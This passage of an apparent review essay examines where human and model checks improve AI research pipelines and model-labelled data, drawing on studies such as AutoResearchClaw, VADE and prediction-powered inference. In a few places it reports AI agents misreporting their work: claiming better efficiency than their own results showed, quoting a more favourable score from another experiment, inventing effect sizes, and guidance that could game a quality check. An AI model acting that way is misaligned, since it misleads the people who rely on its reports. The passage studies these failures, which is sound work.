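In AutoResearchClaw, agents search the literature, form hypotheses, design and run an experiment, analyse the results and write the paper. Liu and colleagues ran ten topics, all small studies comparing computational methods, under each of seven patterns of guidance.

Early guidance covered the choice of literature, the hypotheses and the design of the experiment. Late guidance covered the analysis of the results, the draft and a final quality check. Another pattern covered these six stages, and the system could also pause for guidance when it was uncertain. A three-gate pattern covered only the literature, the design and the final check. In the remaining patterns, the agents received guidance at the boundaries between phases, at every stage, or not at all.

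Scripts provided the guidance in these runs, and no people took part. Each pattern received the same content at the stages it covered. A paper counted as accepted if its quality score was at least 5 out of 10.

| Guidance | Stages covered | Valid papers | Average score of valid papers | Share of valid papers accepted | Accepted papers out of ten topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 25.0% | 2 |
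| Early only | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 37.5% | 3 |
| Late only | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 50.0% | 3 |
| Three gates | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 50.0% | 5 |
| Early and late | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 87.5% | 7 |
| Phase boundaries | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 42.9% | 3 |
| Every stage | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 50.0% | 5 |

The published acceptance rates and average scores leave out topics for which the pipeline produced no valid paper. Late guidance and the three gates both have a 50% acceptance rate, but late guidance had three papers accepted and the gates had five. If an invalid run counts as zero, early and late guidance together average 5.8 and guidance at every stage averages 5.2, so the gap shrinks from 2.1 points to 0.6.

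### Bad designs and unsupported claims

Early guidance mainly fixed experiments that the pipeline could not have completed. On one topic, it cut the design from 240 combinations of settings to a feasible 60 and specified which statistical tests the agents should use. Early guidance alone hardly raised the average score, because a workable design does not stop agents from claiming more than their results show.

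Late guidance made the conclusions match the measurements and ensured that the papers stated their limits. It produced some of the strongest individual papers, but only six of the ten topics led to a valid one. AutoResearchClaw checks for a usable measurement before the agents write a draft, and it stops if there is none. Across all seven patterns, 11 of the 13 invalid runs ended at this check, where better wording could not help because the experiment had produced no usable results. Some of these runs failed because a software package was missing or a dataset would not load, and others because the design was too ambitious for the time available.

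This happened in one topic, T10, where the agents had to compare methods of cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly hold back part of their data to estimate how well a model will perform on new data. A method is biased if its estimates tend to be too high or too low. In the run without guidance, all eight methods had exactly zero bias and zero variation, so the results could not show which one was better. An automatic check had flagged the identical results, but the run continued. A later check for invented numbers also passed the paper, because the experiment had produced those zeros.

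In the run with early and late guidance, the agents had scripted instructions to make sure that the methods gave different results, that a slow method would finish in time, and that the recorded results supported every claim in the paper. The paper reported differences among nine methods and described them as exploratory. It scored 8.0, compared with 4.0 for the paper produced without guidance.

A reviewer who first saw the unguided run at the drafting stage could have required the paper to state that its comparison had failed, but there would still have been no comparison to report. AutoResearchClaw lets agents return to an earlier stage after analysing their results, so a late reviewer could order a new experiment, but the agents would then have to do the experimental work a second time.

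Some of the improvement on T10 may have been luck. AutoResearchClaw has several agents debate each design. In the guided run, one warned about the slow method and another questioned whether the design could detect any differences. No agent raised either objection in the unguided run.

### Why review at both ends adds more

Early guidance alone raised the number of accepted papers from two to three, as did late guidance alone. Using both raised it to seven. Late guidance therefore added one accepted paper without early guidance and four with it.

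This can happen whenever either of two errors would spoil the result on its own. Suppose that half of all designs are sound and that, independently, half of all papers make only claims that their results support. Without review, 25% of papers are good. A perfect check of the designs raises that to 50%, and adding a perfect check of the claims raises it to 100%. The second check adds twice as much as the first, regardless of their order. In the formula for marginal accuracy, F is low if a second error is likely to spoil the result after the reviewer has fixed the first.

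The three-gate pattern supports this explanation. It used as many interventions as early or late guidance alone but covered both ends of the pipeline, and it produced five accepted papers instead of three. It differed from early guidance only in covering the final check instead of the hypotheses.

Compared with no guidance, the gates also needed the fewest interventions for each additional accepted paper, at 10. Early and late guidance together needed 12, and guidance at every stage needed about 77. The last two figures are based on the published table, which lists 6 and 23 interventions per run. In their discussion, Liu and colleagues instead give 19 and 29, which would raise the figures to 38 and 97 and still leave the gates with the fewest.

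### How much could be chance?

With ten topics per pattern, chance could explain most of these differences. If the pattern of guidance had no effect, a gap as large as seven accepted papers to two would occur about 7% of the time, and one as large as seven to five about 65% of the time.

The number of valid papers also varies in ways that the guidance cannot easily explain. Runs with late guidance and runs with no guidance follow the same process until the agents analyse their results, and most of the problems that make a run invalid have already happened by then. Yet late guidance led to six valid papers, while no guidance led to eight. Similarly, the six-stage pattern includes all three gates but produced two fewer valid papers than the gates alone.

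Liu and colleagues also ran the same ten topics three times each without guidance and kept the best-scoring paper for each topic. All ten topics now led to a finished paper, and the average score was 5.62, higher than for any pattern of guidance except early and late together. But only three papers were good enough for acceptance, compared with five for the three gates. A run cost roughly $3–15 in model use, so for some users two extra attempts would be cheaper than an expert's time.

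A comparison on 25 topics, more than in the earlier one, found a smaller benefit. Model graders with a detailed rubric scored the code, the experiment and the analysis, but not a finished paper. Guidance raised the average score from 0.596 to 0.648 out of 1. Nearly four fifths of the gain came from better analysis of the results, while the score for running the experiments successfully rose only from 0.562 to 0.578. If early guidance mainly works by making experiments feasible, that score should have risen more.

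Liu and colleagues do not explain how they scored the papers in the seven-pattern experiment. On T10, the scores came from the pipeline's own final quality check, which also received guidance. A script that shows the agents how to pass that check could raise the score more than it improves the paper.

The scripts also leave out one of the hardest parts of review, which is thinking of the right question. A live reviewer would have to think to ask whether the cross-validation methods give different results, but the script already includes that question. Like Gulati and colleagues' experiment on late messages, this one therefore measures how much good guidance helps, not how likely a person is to provide it.

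### Why did guidance at every stage do worse?

Guidance at all 23 stages led to two fewer accepted papers than guidance at only the six stages in the early-and-late pattern. On topics where the two could be compared, its papers also scored 2.16 points lower on average. Because the 23 stages include those six, guidance at every stage should have done at least as well if both patterns received the same guidance at the six shared stages.

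Liu and colleagues attribute this to approvals at unimportant stages, which they say add "noise without information". But an approval leaves the work unchanged, so it is hard to see how it could make the paper worse. A more likely explanation is that the guidance differed in content. Their appendix describes guidance at every stage as "mostly approve actions" and the six-stage pattern as "full intervention". If approvals replaced written advice at some of the six important stages, the agents received less advice there. The six-stage pattern could also pause at other stages when the system was uncertain, which may be why the discussion section reports 19 interventions instead of 6. The result could also be due to chance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that reviewing too many stages does harm.

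*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) also suggests that the content of the guidance matters. In it, an agent designed tests for AI models and tried to make them hard to pass. On one test, three models scored between 80 and 90 when the agent had no feedback on its proposal, between 81 and 84.4 when it had only general comments, and between 39.1 and 51.2 when it had detailed comments at the same stage. Detailed comments lowered the scores by 28 to 46.5 points in all six combinations of test and model. Asking for a person's opinion at the right stage therefore does not guarantee a benefit, although the version without feedback came from a single run and a harder test is not always a better one.

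An earlier experiment with real researchers found that review at every stage helped. In *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025), researchers read the agents' work after each part of a project, from the literature review to the final report, and could approve it or send it back with notes. Outside reviewers gave the resulting papers 4.38 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.8 for papers that agents wrote alone. Scores for technical quality and soundness rose, but those for significance and contribution barely changed. The researchers also reported difficulty getting the agents to do exactly what they had in mind. Because the researchers reviewed every part, the experiment cannot show which reviews produced the gain.

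Schmidgall and colleagues also found that automated reviewers gave the papers that agents wrote alone an average score of 6.1, while human reviewers gave them 3.8. That gap is about four times as large as the improvement from human guidance. The models in that study are now old, but a newer study that relies on a model's scores still needs some human scores for comparison.

### Rescuing runs that have stalled

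Human guidance may be most valuable when agents have stopped making progress. *Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents PaperClaw, a research pipeline in which a person can step in at any stage. A model gave 6.5 out of 10 to a paper that PaperClaw wrote alone and 7.0 to one written with human guidance, although the researchers describe the two as tied at 7.0. The two papers scored the same on soundness and experimental rigour, and the guided paper's advantage was mainly clarity. On another paper, PaperClaw worked alone and got no further than checking whether the experiment was feasible. With no results to report, that paper scored 3.0.

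Ye and colleagues conclude that guidance mainly helps the weakest runs. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. The guided and unguided papers were on different topics, and they do not report what happened when somebody guided the stalled run. Their judge also gave example papers from AutoResearchClaw an average of 4.3, far below the 7.27 that Liu and colleagues report for their best pattern. The papers may differ, but the two studies' scores are not on a common scale.

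PaperClaw can also do part of an early reviewer's job automatically. Before each experiment, it compares the computing power the plan needs with what is available and skips any experiment that is too large. This check could have caught the design with 240 combinations, but it would not have caught T10's problem, because that experiment finished but produced nothing useful.

*RSI-Master* (2026) reports a more direct comparison, though of only one run. A system that tries to improve a language model without human help had reached 23.33% on a mathematics competition with 30 problems. An expert then read the results so far and suggested what to try next. The guided run solved one more problem, reaching 26.67% within 1.65 hours, while the original run stayed at 23.33% until the end of its 12 hours.

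Reviewers who step in only when a run shows signs of stalling would save time on runs that are going well. But T10 would not have looked stalled, because the agents finished the paper. In that run, the warning about identical results was a better reason to call in a reviewer than a lack of progress.

### Four checks by models and programs

Most of the evidence so far concerns guidance that people wrote. *VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which models and programs do the checking. The pipeline writes test tasks for AI agents from public documents, such as company filings and court records. Each task has a question, a hidden reference answer, and a list of what a correct answer must contain. The pipeline delivered 1,000 tasks in finance and 372 in law.

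A model first selects quotations as evidence and builds the reference answer from them. A program then looks for each quotation in the source and redoes the arithmetic. In the next step, independent reproduction, a second model works out the answer from the same evidence without seeing the reference answer. A model writes the question and the scoring list only after this step. In the validity review, a reviewer sees only what the test-taker will see and judges whether the question has a single answer that can be found. The consistency review compares the question, the reference answer, the scoring list and the sources.

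| Check | Finance | Law | Percentage of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation missing from the source | about 6% | about 9% | Outputs of individual steps |
| Defect exposed by independent reproduction | 5.9% | 16.2% | Candidate tasks |
| Returned by the validity review | 22% | 7% | Tasks at their first review |
| Returned by the consistency review | 47% | 38% | Tasks at their first review |

The consistency review returned the most tasks in both fields. It is the first check that covers both the question and the scoring list, and mismatches between them were the most common reason for repairs. For example, the list might require a detail that the question did not ask for, or reject a reasonable equivalent answer.

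### Defects found and accuracy added

A check can find many defects and still add little accuracy if another check would have found them too, so the consistency review may not be the most valuable check despite these percentages.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 market reports contain a harmful error, and that two checks run one after the other. Each check catches 60% of the errors it sees, their misses are independent, and someone fixes every error caught. The first check finds 12 errors and the second finds 4.8 of the remaining 8, which leaves 3.2. Either check alone would find 12 and leave 8, so adding the other improves accuracy by 4.8 percentage points. Swapping the checks would change how many errors each one finds, but not how much accuracy it adds.

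These two checks target the same errors, so each adds less when the other is already in place. In AutoResearchClaw, by contrast, early and late guidance dealt with different problems, and each was more valuable when combined with the other.

Many of the defects VADE's checks found may also have done little harm. A mismatch between the question and the scoring list makes the test unfair, but the reference answer can still be correct. The percentages measure different things, too. One task passes through many steps, so a 6% rejection rate for individual outputs may affect far more than 6% of tasks.

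To measure what a check adds, researchers have to remove it, leave the others in place and count the defects in the finished tasks. Chen and colleagues tabulate each step's contribution, but they did not run this test on the quotation check or the two reviews. They assume that every task a review returned would otherwise have gone out unrepaired. This probably overstates the value of the validity review, because the later consistency review could have caught some of the same problems.

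A test of the whole pipeline compared its tasks with 50 finance tasks that the same model wrote directly from the sources, with no separate checks. The reference answer had a defect in 16 of those 50 tasks, compared with 4 of 50 from the full pipeline. The pipeline lowered the share of defective tasks by 24 percentage points, even though the consistency review alone had returned 47% of the finance tasks.

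Not all of those 24 points come from review, because the pipeline also builds its answers differently, in small steps from selected quotations. The researchers looked for defects with a source review and an independent reproduction, which are similar to the pipeline's own checks, so they may have missed errors that such checks tend to overlook. Of the 16 defective tasks, the source review found 12, and only the reproduction found the other 4.

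Changing the order of the work can prevent some defects before any check. In 20 attempts to write the question first and then look for its answer, 5 questions needed corrections to details such as a threshold or the basis for a comparison. When a model wrote the question last for the same 20, only 1 needed such corrections.

### Reproducing an answer without seeing it

Chen and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary review could replace independent reproduction. They collected 133 defects that reproduction had exposed and asked a model to check the unrepaired answers and their evidence for mistakes. The same model then did a second review that built on the first. Across both reviews, it identified 57% of the defects, came close on another 11%, and missed 32%.

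Most of the missed defects were serious. In 29 of the 42 cases, the repair had changed the main conclusion. The reviews usually caught missing evidence and wrong numbers, but they missed 16 of the 28 defects where the answer was internally consistent and the evidence also supported another answer. A reviewer who starts from the evidence may find that other answer, while one who follows somebody else's reasoning can agree with every step without noticing it.

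The test favours reproduction because it includes only defects that reproduction had found. An ordinary review might catch others that reproduction misses. Later checks in the pipeline might also have caught some of the 42 defects.

Reproduction also needs a third model to compare the second model's answer with the first, item by item, and check both against the evidence. This is because the answers can differ when the second model makes a mistake, or agree when both rest on the same wrong assumption. If the fault lies in the task, the task returns to the stage where the fault began. If the second model made the mistake, reproduction starts again.

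Even a check by a second model cannot correct a poor choice of evidence. In one banking task, the second model reproduced the reference answer. But the question allowed other sources, and one of them supported a different answer, based on an amount for California. The second model could not have found that answer because it saw only the evidence selected for the task.

A colleague who estimated the Dutch market from the agent's sources would also miss leasing schemes if none of those sources covered them. Someone would have to look for sources independently to find that gap.

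### Which checks need the strongest reviewer?

A weaker reviewer is good enough at some stages but not at others. Chen and colleagues had a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, separately redo each of 81 steps in the construction of one finance task. Its work was usable unchanged at 27 steps, compared with 57 for the stronger models that had originally done the work.

The smaller model's work and the original work were both usable at 5 of 7 steps that included classifying the task, writing the question and looking for duplicates. In the two groups of steps devoted mainly to reviews and repairs, the smaller model's work was usable at 4 of 23 steps and the original work at 16. The smaller model often identified a problem and then gave reasons to dismiss it.

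In one task, the question asked for a ranking of changes in electricity capacity but did not say whether to use megawatts or percentages, which give different orders. The scoring list accepted only megawatts. Several steps in the original run missed this ambiguity. At the last step, the coordinating model accepted an objection from the validity review and repaired the question. The smaller model received the same objection but rejected it. This is only one task, but it suggests using the best reviewer to decide whether work may pass, and leaving routine comparisons to cheaper models or programs.

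### What gets through, and what the next check would find

Two reviewers with backgrounds in finance read 186 of the finished finance tasks. After a second look at the tasks that either had flagged, one of them confirmed a substantive problem in 12 (6.5%). In nine of these, the scoring list required more than the question asked for. The consistency review is meant to catch this kind of mismatch. It returned more tasks than any other check but also missed most of the defects that remained, because mismatches were more common than other defects to begin with. If one more check were added in finance, another review of the scoring list would probably help more than another search for misquoted sources, since the reviewers found no quotation problems.

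The more defects earlier checks have removed, the more likely a new objection is to be a false alarm. Chen and colleagues had two recent models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, review 50 finished tasks in each of four fields. In finance, Claude flagged 14 tasks and GPT-6 flagged 12. Both found all five tasks where the experts had confirmed a problem, but Claude's other nine flags and GPT-6's other seven were false alarms. In medicine, each model flagged three tasks, and closer checking confirmed none of them.

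During production, VADE uses a separate model to confirm each objection from the two reviews before anyone changes the task. A market report's need for a similar rule grows with each review it passes.

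## Should reviewers check the raw data or the conclusion drawn from them?

A program can look up a quotation in its source, as VADE's does, but it cannot confirm a judgement, such as whether an advertisement is for a cargo bike. In many pipelines, a model makes thousands of such judgements and a program calculates a conclusion from them. A reviewer who checks a random sample of the judgements can estimate how far the model's errors have shifted the result. Correcting only the sampled judgements barely improves the result. Conclusions that interpret data need a separate check, because they can be wrong even if every figure behind them is right.

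### Random and systematic errors

Suppose the bicycle maker's agent collects 10,000 cargo bike prices and misreads each by about €100, too high as often as too low. If the errors are independent, the average price is off by about €1, which is €100 divided by the square root of 10,000. If the agent instead leaves sales tax out of every price, the average is too low by the full amount of the tax, however many prices it collects.

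Errors in yes-or-no labels cancel only if the model makes as many false positives as false negatives. Suppose a model reads 10,000 advertisements for electric bikes and decides whether each is for a cargo bike. It recognises 90% of the cargo bikes (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 90% of the other bikes (its specificity).

| True share of cargo bikes | Other bikes labelled as cargo bikes | Cargo bikes missed | Share the model reports |
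|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 950 | 50 | 14% |
| 25% | 750 | 250 | 30% |
| 50% | 500 | 500 | 50% |

The model labels 90% of the advertisements correctly in every row, but its reported share is right only in the last row. If the true share grew fivefold, from 5% to 25%, the reported share would roughly double.

Comparisons between groups can also be wrong when the model's specificity differs between them. Suppose that cargo bikes make up 25% of the advertisements in both Amsterdam and Rotterdam, but the model's specificity is 90% in Amsterdam and 80% in Rotterdam, where sellers write shorter descriptions. The model would classify 30% of the advertisements in Amsterdam and 37.5% of those in Rotterdam as cargo bikes, even though the true shares are equal.

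The usual margin of error does not account for labeling errors. With 10,000 labels and a reported share of 30%, the 95% confidence interval runs from 29.1% to 30.9%, which excludes the true share of 25%. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a study with labels that were 90% accurate and found that the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

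### Two ways to use 500 checks

Suppose the true share is 25% and a reviewer checks 500 of the 10,000 advertisements at random. On average, the reviewer finds 50 wrong labels, about three quarters of which are other bikes labelled as cargo bikes. Correcting only these labels lowers the reported share from 30% to 29.75%. This removes 5% of the bias, because the reviewer has checked 5% of the advertisements.

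The same 500 checks improve accuracy far more when they are used to measure the model's error. On average, the model labels 30% of the sample as cargo bikes and the reviewer labels 25%, so the model's figure is 5 points too high. Subtracting those 5 points from the model's figure for all the advertisements gives 25%. A single sample will give a slightly different answer, but the method has no bias.

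To write this as a formula, let Z be the correct label (1 for a cargo bike, 0 for any other) and g the model's label. The reviewer checks L advertisements and leaves U unchecked. The estimate of the true share is

(average of g over the U unchecked) + (average of Z − g over the L checked)

Its expected value is E[g] + E[Z] − E[g] = E[Z], the true share, however badly the model labels. The two averages come from different advertisements, so their variances add:

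Var(g) / U + Var(Z − g) / L

The model labels 30% of advertisements as cargo bikes, so Var(g) is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The difference Z − g is 0 for a correct label and either 1 or −1 for a wrong one. Since 10% of labels are wrong and the average difference is −0.05, its variance is 0.10 − 0.05<sup>2</sup> = 0.0975. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is therefore

√(0.21 / 9,500 + 0.0975 / 500) = 0.0147

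or about 1.5 percentage points. The 500 human labels alone would give √(0.25 × 0.75 / 500), or about 1.9 points. Most of the improvement over the uncorrected 30% thus comes from the human checks, and the model's labels make the result somewhat more precise.

This method is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), where they also apply it to quantiles and regression coefficients. *PPI++* (2023) points out that the original method can do worse than human labels alone when the model is inaccurate, and fixes this by adjusting how much weight the model's labels get. In the version set out in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the analyst multiplies g by a number λ wherever it appears. If λ is 0, the estimate ignores the model, and if λ is 1, it is the estimate above. Minimising the variance gives

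λ = Cov(Z, g) / [Var(g) × (1 + L/U)]

which is 0.68 for the advertisements. The table compares the methods for two models.

| | 90% sensitivity and specificity | 80% sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Bias without checks | 5 points | 10 points |
| Standard error, 500 human labels alone | 1.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Standard error, model and checks, λ = 1 | 1.5 points | 2.0 points |
| Standard error, model and checks, best λ | 1.3 points | 1.6 points |

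With the better model and the best λ, 500 checks are as precise as about 1,090 human labels alone.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives formulas for how many checks a study needs and warns that analysts who treat a model's labels as correct will plan too few. Reaching a standard error of 1 point would take about 1,900 human labels alone, or about 900 if they were combined with the better model's labels.

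*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests that experts check 5–10% of the documents. But precision depends mainly on the number of checks, not the percentage. Checking 5% of 1,000 advertisements would mean only 50 checks, which would give a standard error of about 4 points even with the best λ.

### Correcting a regression

Many conclusions come from a regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with other factors, such as how the share of cargo bikes varies with city size. Egami and colleagues' method, design-based supervised learning, replaces each document's label with a corrected value. In its simplest form, this is

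g + (R / π) × (Z − g)

R is 1 if an expert checked the document and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the expert would check it. In the example, π is 500/10,000, or 0.05, so each checked advertisement stands for 20. An unchecked advertisement keeps the model's label. If the expert finds that the model has labelled an ordinary bike as a cargo bike, the corrected value is 1 + 20 × (0 − 1) = −19. This value makes no sense as a label, but the weighting makes the average right. The analyst then runs the regression on the corrected values.

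The method tolerates any bias in the model's labels, but every document must have a known, nonzero chance of being selected for review. A reviewer who picks advertisements that look odd will find more errors per check, but can't use them to estimate the average error because nobody knows how likely each advertisement was to be picked. On 18 datasets, Egami and colleagues found that the method's estimates had low bias and that its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

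### Choosing which items to check

Reviewers can give items a higher chance of selection where the model's confidence is low, then weight the results to compensate, as Zrnic and Candès (2024) do in *Active Statistical Inference*. Suppose the model has low confidence on 2,000 advertisements, where it is wrong 40% of the time, and high confidence on the other 8,000, where it is wrong 2.5% of the time. If a reviewer checks 250 from each group, those 500 checks are roughly as informative as 780 random ones.

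The gain depends on how well the model's confidence predicts its errors. If the model were wrong 10% of the time in both groups, the same 500 checks would be only as useful as about 370 random ones. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns of this problem, and *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) addresses it by learning a selection rule from the data. A bicycle maker who doesn't know how reliable the model's confidence is could start with a random sample.

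Ordinary confidence intervals lose their guarantee if reviewers keep checking until the result looks precise enough. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops intervals that stay valid in that case. The simpler solution is to fix the number of checks in advance.

### How often do model labels lead to wrong conclusions?

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on 37 labelling tasks from published social science. They used the models' labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one supported by human labels for the same documents.

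The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%. GPT-4o's labels showed an effect in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels showed an effect, GPT-4o's showed none in 32% of cases and the opposite effect in 4%. These models are much weaker than current ones, but better labels did not guarantee a correct conclusion. In one task, labels that scored 93% on F1, a common accuracy measure, still led to wrong conclusions half the time. For several models and tasks, the labels distorted the results more than the same number of random errors would have, which suggests the errors were systematic.

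The study also tested both ways of using human checks. Correction in place, where human labels replace some of the model's, still gave false positives in 30–38% of cases where there was no effect, when the statistical test should allow only 5%. A method that combined active selection with a correction for the model's average error lowered the rate to about 5% with only 100 human labels. Correcting for the model's error also raised the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points, because it widens the confidence intervals.

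On average, 1,000 human labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions (about 20%) than any method that used model labels. This is surprising, since the best λ can never make an estimate less precise than human labels alone. One possible reason is that an analyst has to estimate the correction from the same few human labels. Some datasets were also so small that 1,000 labels covered more than half the documents, which left little for the model labels to add.

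### When the human labels are wrong

All these corrections move the estimate towards the human checkers' judgments. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators of more than 10,000 texts rarely marked a speaker attribute that was absent, but they often missed about half of those present. These results come mainly from texts where people and a model disagreed, so the annotators probably did better overall.

If the checkers missed half the cargo bikes in their sample, the correction would move the estimate from 30% to 12.5%, further from the true 25% than before. *WhoSaidIt* suggests a safeguard. Annotators judged each text before they saw the model's answer, and the disagreements then revealed some of what the annotators had missed.

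Another approach needs no expert labels. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) corrects a result by comparing several imperfect sets of labels. The method assumes that errors in the different sets are independent once the analyst has accounted for known features of the documents. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models share many errors, so using three models would not by itself satisfy that assumption.

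### From correct figures to wrong interpretations

A reviewer can use a sample to estimate the error in a calculated share, but many reports also include interpretations of the measurements. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that analyses data and reads papers for up to 12 hours before writing reports. Experts judged 102 statements from three of the system's reports by trying to reproduce them or find support in the literature, without seeing its code or citations. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

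| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

An expert who checked a synthesis statement would find an error 42% of the time, compared with 15% for a data analysis statement. The sample is small, though, and the true error rate for synthesis statements could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 64%.

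A high error rate in the conclusions does not prove that the errors began there. If each synthesis statement rested on one data analysis and one statement from the literature, and added no error of its own, about 70% would be accurate (0.855 × 0.821). With more inputs, inherited errors alone could explain why only 57.9% were accurate. Mitchener and colleagues instead attribute the low accuracy to Kosmos's tendency to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable. Evaluators also found its claims too strong, and rerunning the code would not reveal either fault.

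Nusrat (2025) found a similar mixture in *When AI Does Science*, an independent test of Kosmos's work on radiation biology, judging one discovery well supported, one plausible but uncertain, and one hypothesis false. The audit compared the claims with what chance or simpler explanations would produce, which takes more than checking the calculations.

The company behind Kosmos has since rebuilt it around an agent that writes its own code, so the 2025 results may not describe the current version. *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) gives no new accuracy figures by type of statement.

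*ScientistOne* (2026) reports a newer comparison by type of claim, covering 75 computer science papers from five AI research systems. One of the five, also called ScientistOne, records the evidence for each claim as it works.

| Claim | Four earlier systems | ScientistOne |
|---|---|---|
| Reported score matches a new run of the code | 30 of 48 papers | 12 of 12 papers |
| Cited work exists | 712 of 778 references | 337 of 337 references |
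| Description of the method matches the code | 25 of 60 papers | 14 of 15 papers |

Many of the errors were mismatches between the data and the paper. One system's code scored 22.79, but its paper reported 25.39, a more favourable score from a different experiment. A reviewer who checked only whether 25.39 appeared in the records would have missed the error. In AutoResearchClaw, the agents that wrote the paper could not see how the code worked, and only 3 of 15 method descriptions matched the code. For another system, part of the mismatch came from how the researchers had adapted it to the tasks.

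In *Science One Framework*, Meng and Pfister (2026) explain that the audit requires every claim to have recorded evidence that supports it. ScientistOne's papers still had some faults. Of 639 numerical claims, 627 matched the experimental log, but an automated reviewer accepted only 6 of the 15 papers. Some of the rejected papers used exaggerated phrases such as "near-optimal", which the checks on numbers did not cover.

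*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) describes an agent that reported better training efficiency although its own results showed 23% more computation and 18% more running time. The figures were right and the conclusion would have sounded reasonable on its own, so a reviewer had to compare the two to see the error.

The agent can help reviewers by marking which statements are interpretations. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) had AI tools label each statement as a direct finding, an author's interpretation or an inference across articles. With such labels, the bicycle maker's reviewer could trace a sales figure to its table and, for an inference such as "demand will keep growing", ask what else could explain the data.

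### Studies lost before the synthesis

A systematic review draws a joint conclusion from all the research on a question, often one about a medical treatment. Researchers search databases, screen the records for relevant studies, extract their results and combine them. Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) point out in *PARIS* that a record the search misses cannot be recovered when the results are combined. A study wrongly rejected at screening is also lost unless somebody returns to the rejected records.

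Cruz and colleagues summarise several tests of AI at these stages. In 2025, the system TrialMind found 71–83% of the relevant studies in its searches. Another 2025 system, otto-SR, kept 96.7% of relevant records at screening, while human reviewers kept 81.7%. Both rejected about 98% of the irrelevant records. People reviewed the discrepancies in otto-SR's work.

Suppose 40 relevant studies exist and a search returns 32 of them among 5,000 records. At the screening rates above, people would keep about 26 of the 32 and the model about 31. The model would also let through about 100 irrelevant records, but somebody can remove these when reading the full papers. Relevant studies rejected during screening are much harder to find. A reviewer who checked 500 random records from the roughly 4,900 that people had rejected would expect to recover 0.6 of a study.

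Screening would recover more relevant studies if a person and a model each checked every record separately and their disagreements were then reviewed. If their misses were independent, both would reject only 0.6% of the relevant studies. Clear instructions also matter. In a 2025 test of 18 models on three reviews, using a model cut one reviewer's workload by 33–93%, but the results depended strongly on the wording of the inclusion criteria.

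Losing studies at random mainly makes the conclusion less precise, but losing a particular kind can bias it. PARIS, a pipeline of 15 agents, stops for a person to judge borderline papers, the adequacy of the collection, and the outline of the synthesis. In a review of AI chatbots in education, the check on the collection led to new searches that increased the number of pre-2023 studies from 1 to 19. Checking the results of the papers already collected would not have filled that gap.

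PARIS's checkpoints did not always work as intended. When the researchers audited two runs, they found incomplete searches, counts that changed between agents, and human decisions that people had delegated or left unrecorded. They have not yet compared its reviews with human ones, so the value of each checkpoint for the final conclusion is unknown.

### Tracing an extracted result

Extraction errors are easier to correct because the source is known. If a reviewer doubts an effect size, the paper is there to open. Many systematic reviews combine results in a weighted average, so an extraction error shifts the conclusion by

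weight of the study × size of the error

If an agent copies an effect of 0.50 as 0.80, the weighted average rises by 0.12 when the study has 40% of the weight, but by only 0.006 when it has 2%. Correcting values in place works well here because a few studies may have most of the weight, whereas the 10,000 advertisements all count equally.

Even when the data are extracted correctly, the wording of the conclusion still needs checking. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, compared agents' answers with the conclusions of Cochrane's systematic reviews in medicine. The agents could search the web but could not open the Cochrane review itself. Each agent's score combined the share of its claims that the review supported with the share of the review's conclusions that it covered. The best agent in the main test scored 0.337 out of 1,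 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411. Cochrane's own conclusions scored 0.95 by the same method.

The researchers read 20 of the agents' logs and found synthesis failures in 18 and errors in finding or selecting sources in 6. Some agents overstated evidence described in their sources as "very uncertain", and some invented effect sizes. The count may understate the search errors, because a study that an agent never found leaves little trace in the agent's log.

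Google's AI Overview had access to the Cochrane reviews, yet 56.3% of its answers contained at least one claim that contradicted them. *From Data to Insights* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial tool for systematic reviews, found no invented citations, but the tool scored lowest on nuance, and some of its claims left out relevant evidence. A reviewer who only checked that each citation was real would have approved those claims.

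## How should limited review time be divided?

Suppose the bicycle maker's market reports have three stages: a plan, the data and a conclusion. Harmful errors occur in 10% of plans, 15% of data sets and 10% of conclusions, independently of each other, and any one of them spoils the report. Without review, the share of correct reports is

0.90 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 68.9%

The table shows what a review of each stage would add on its own. The share fixed is the share of errors that the reviewer both detects and repairs. We assume for now that the reviewer raises no false alarms.

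| Stage | Harmful errors | Share fixed | Minutes | Gain (points) | Gain per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 10% | 50% | 5 | 3.8 | 0.77 |
| Data | 15% | 80% | 60 | 9.7 | 0.16 |
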